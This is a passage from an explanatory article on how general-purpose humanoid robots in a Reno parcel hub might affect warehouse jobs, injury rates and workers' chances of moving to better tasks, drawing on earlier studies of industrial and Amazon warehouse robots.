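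Humanoids could spread faster than industrial robots did, because a company can rent one and put it in an existing workplace without rebuilding the production line. They might also be harder for workers to avoid. A welder displaced by a fixed arm could often move to a job that the arm couldn't do, but a truly general-purpose humanoid could do that job too. Nobody has demonstrated such a robot at a customer's site. Until someone does, the older studies are probably a reasonable guide to the direction of the effects, but not to their size.

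Robots have a better record on injuries. Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that American areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. But these areas also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which suggests that robots harmed people who lost work while making it safer for those who kept it.

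Warehouses are the exception. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the robotic ones, but less severe injuries were 77% higher. Amazon's robots bring shelves to people, who walk and carry less but repeat the same few movements faster. Figure's robots would have the advantage of taking over the repetitive movements, and Gérard's sore forearm after one ten-hour shift shows why a person might be glad to give them up. But if a hub gave robots only some of its belts and expected people at the others to keep pace, those people could have more strain injuries than before.

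### Whether workers move to better tasks

The German study gives some support to Figure's claim that Catalyst's employees in Reno will move to higher-value work, since many German workers changed jobs within the same company. But those workers had strong works councils and long careers with one employer, and American warehouse workers usually have neither.

Looking after the robots can't provide enough of the better jobs for the sorters they displace. Ten workstations running all year would replace about 42 full-time sorters, while keeping one attendant on duty for all ten at all hours would take 4.4 people. Only about one displaced sorter in ten could therefore become an attendant. If each attendant could cover only two stations, there would be work for about half of the sorters, but the robots would then save the operator very little. There will be fewer of these jobs as the robots become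 more reliable.

The other nine would need work elsewhere in the building or with another employer. A growing warehouse might well have work for them, because someone has to unload the extra trailers and pack the extra orders. Those jobs aren't necessarily better, since unloading trailers is heavier work than placing small packages on a belt. An operator that can afford Pickle's or Boston Dynamics' machines may also automate unloading first.

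Catalyst could test the claim by recording what happens to everyone who works at the Reno belts when the robots start. A useful report a year later would give each person's new job, pay and hours, along with the number of injuries at the site. It would also need to compare the number of people the site hired with the year before, since a company can promote all its current sorters and still stop hiring new ones.
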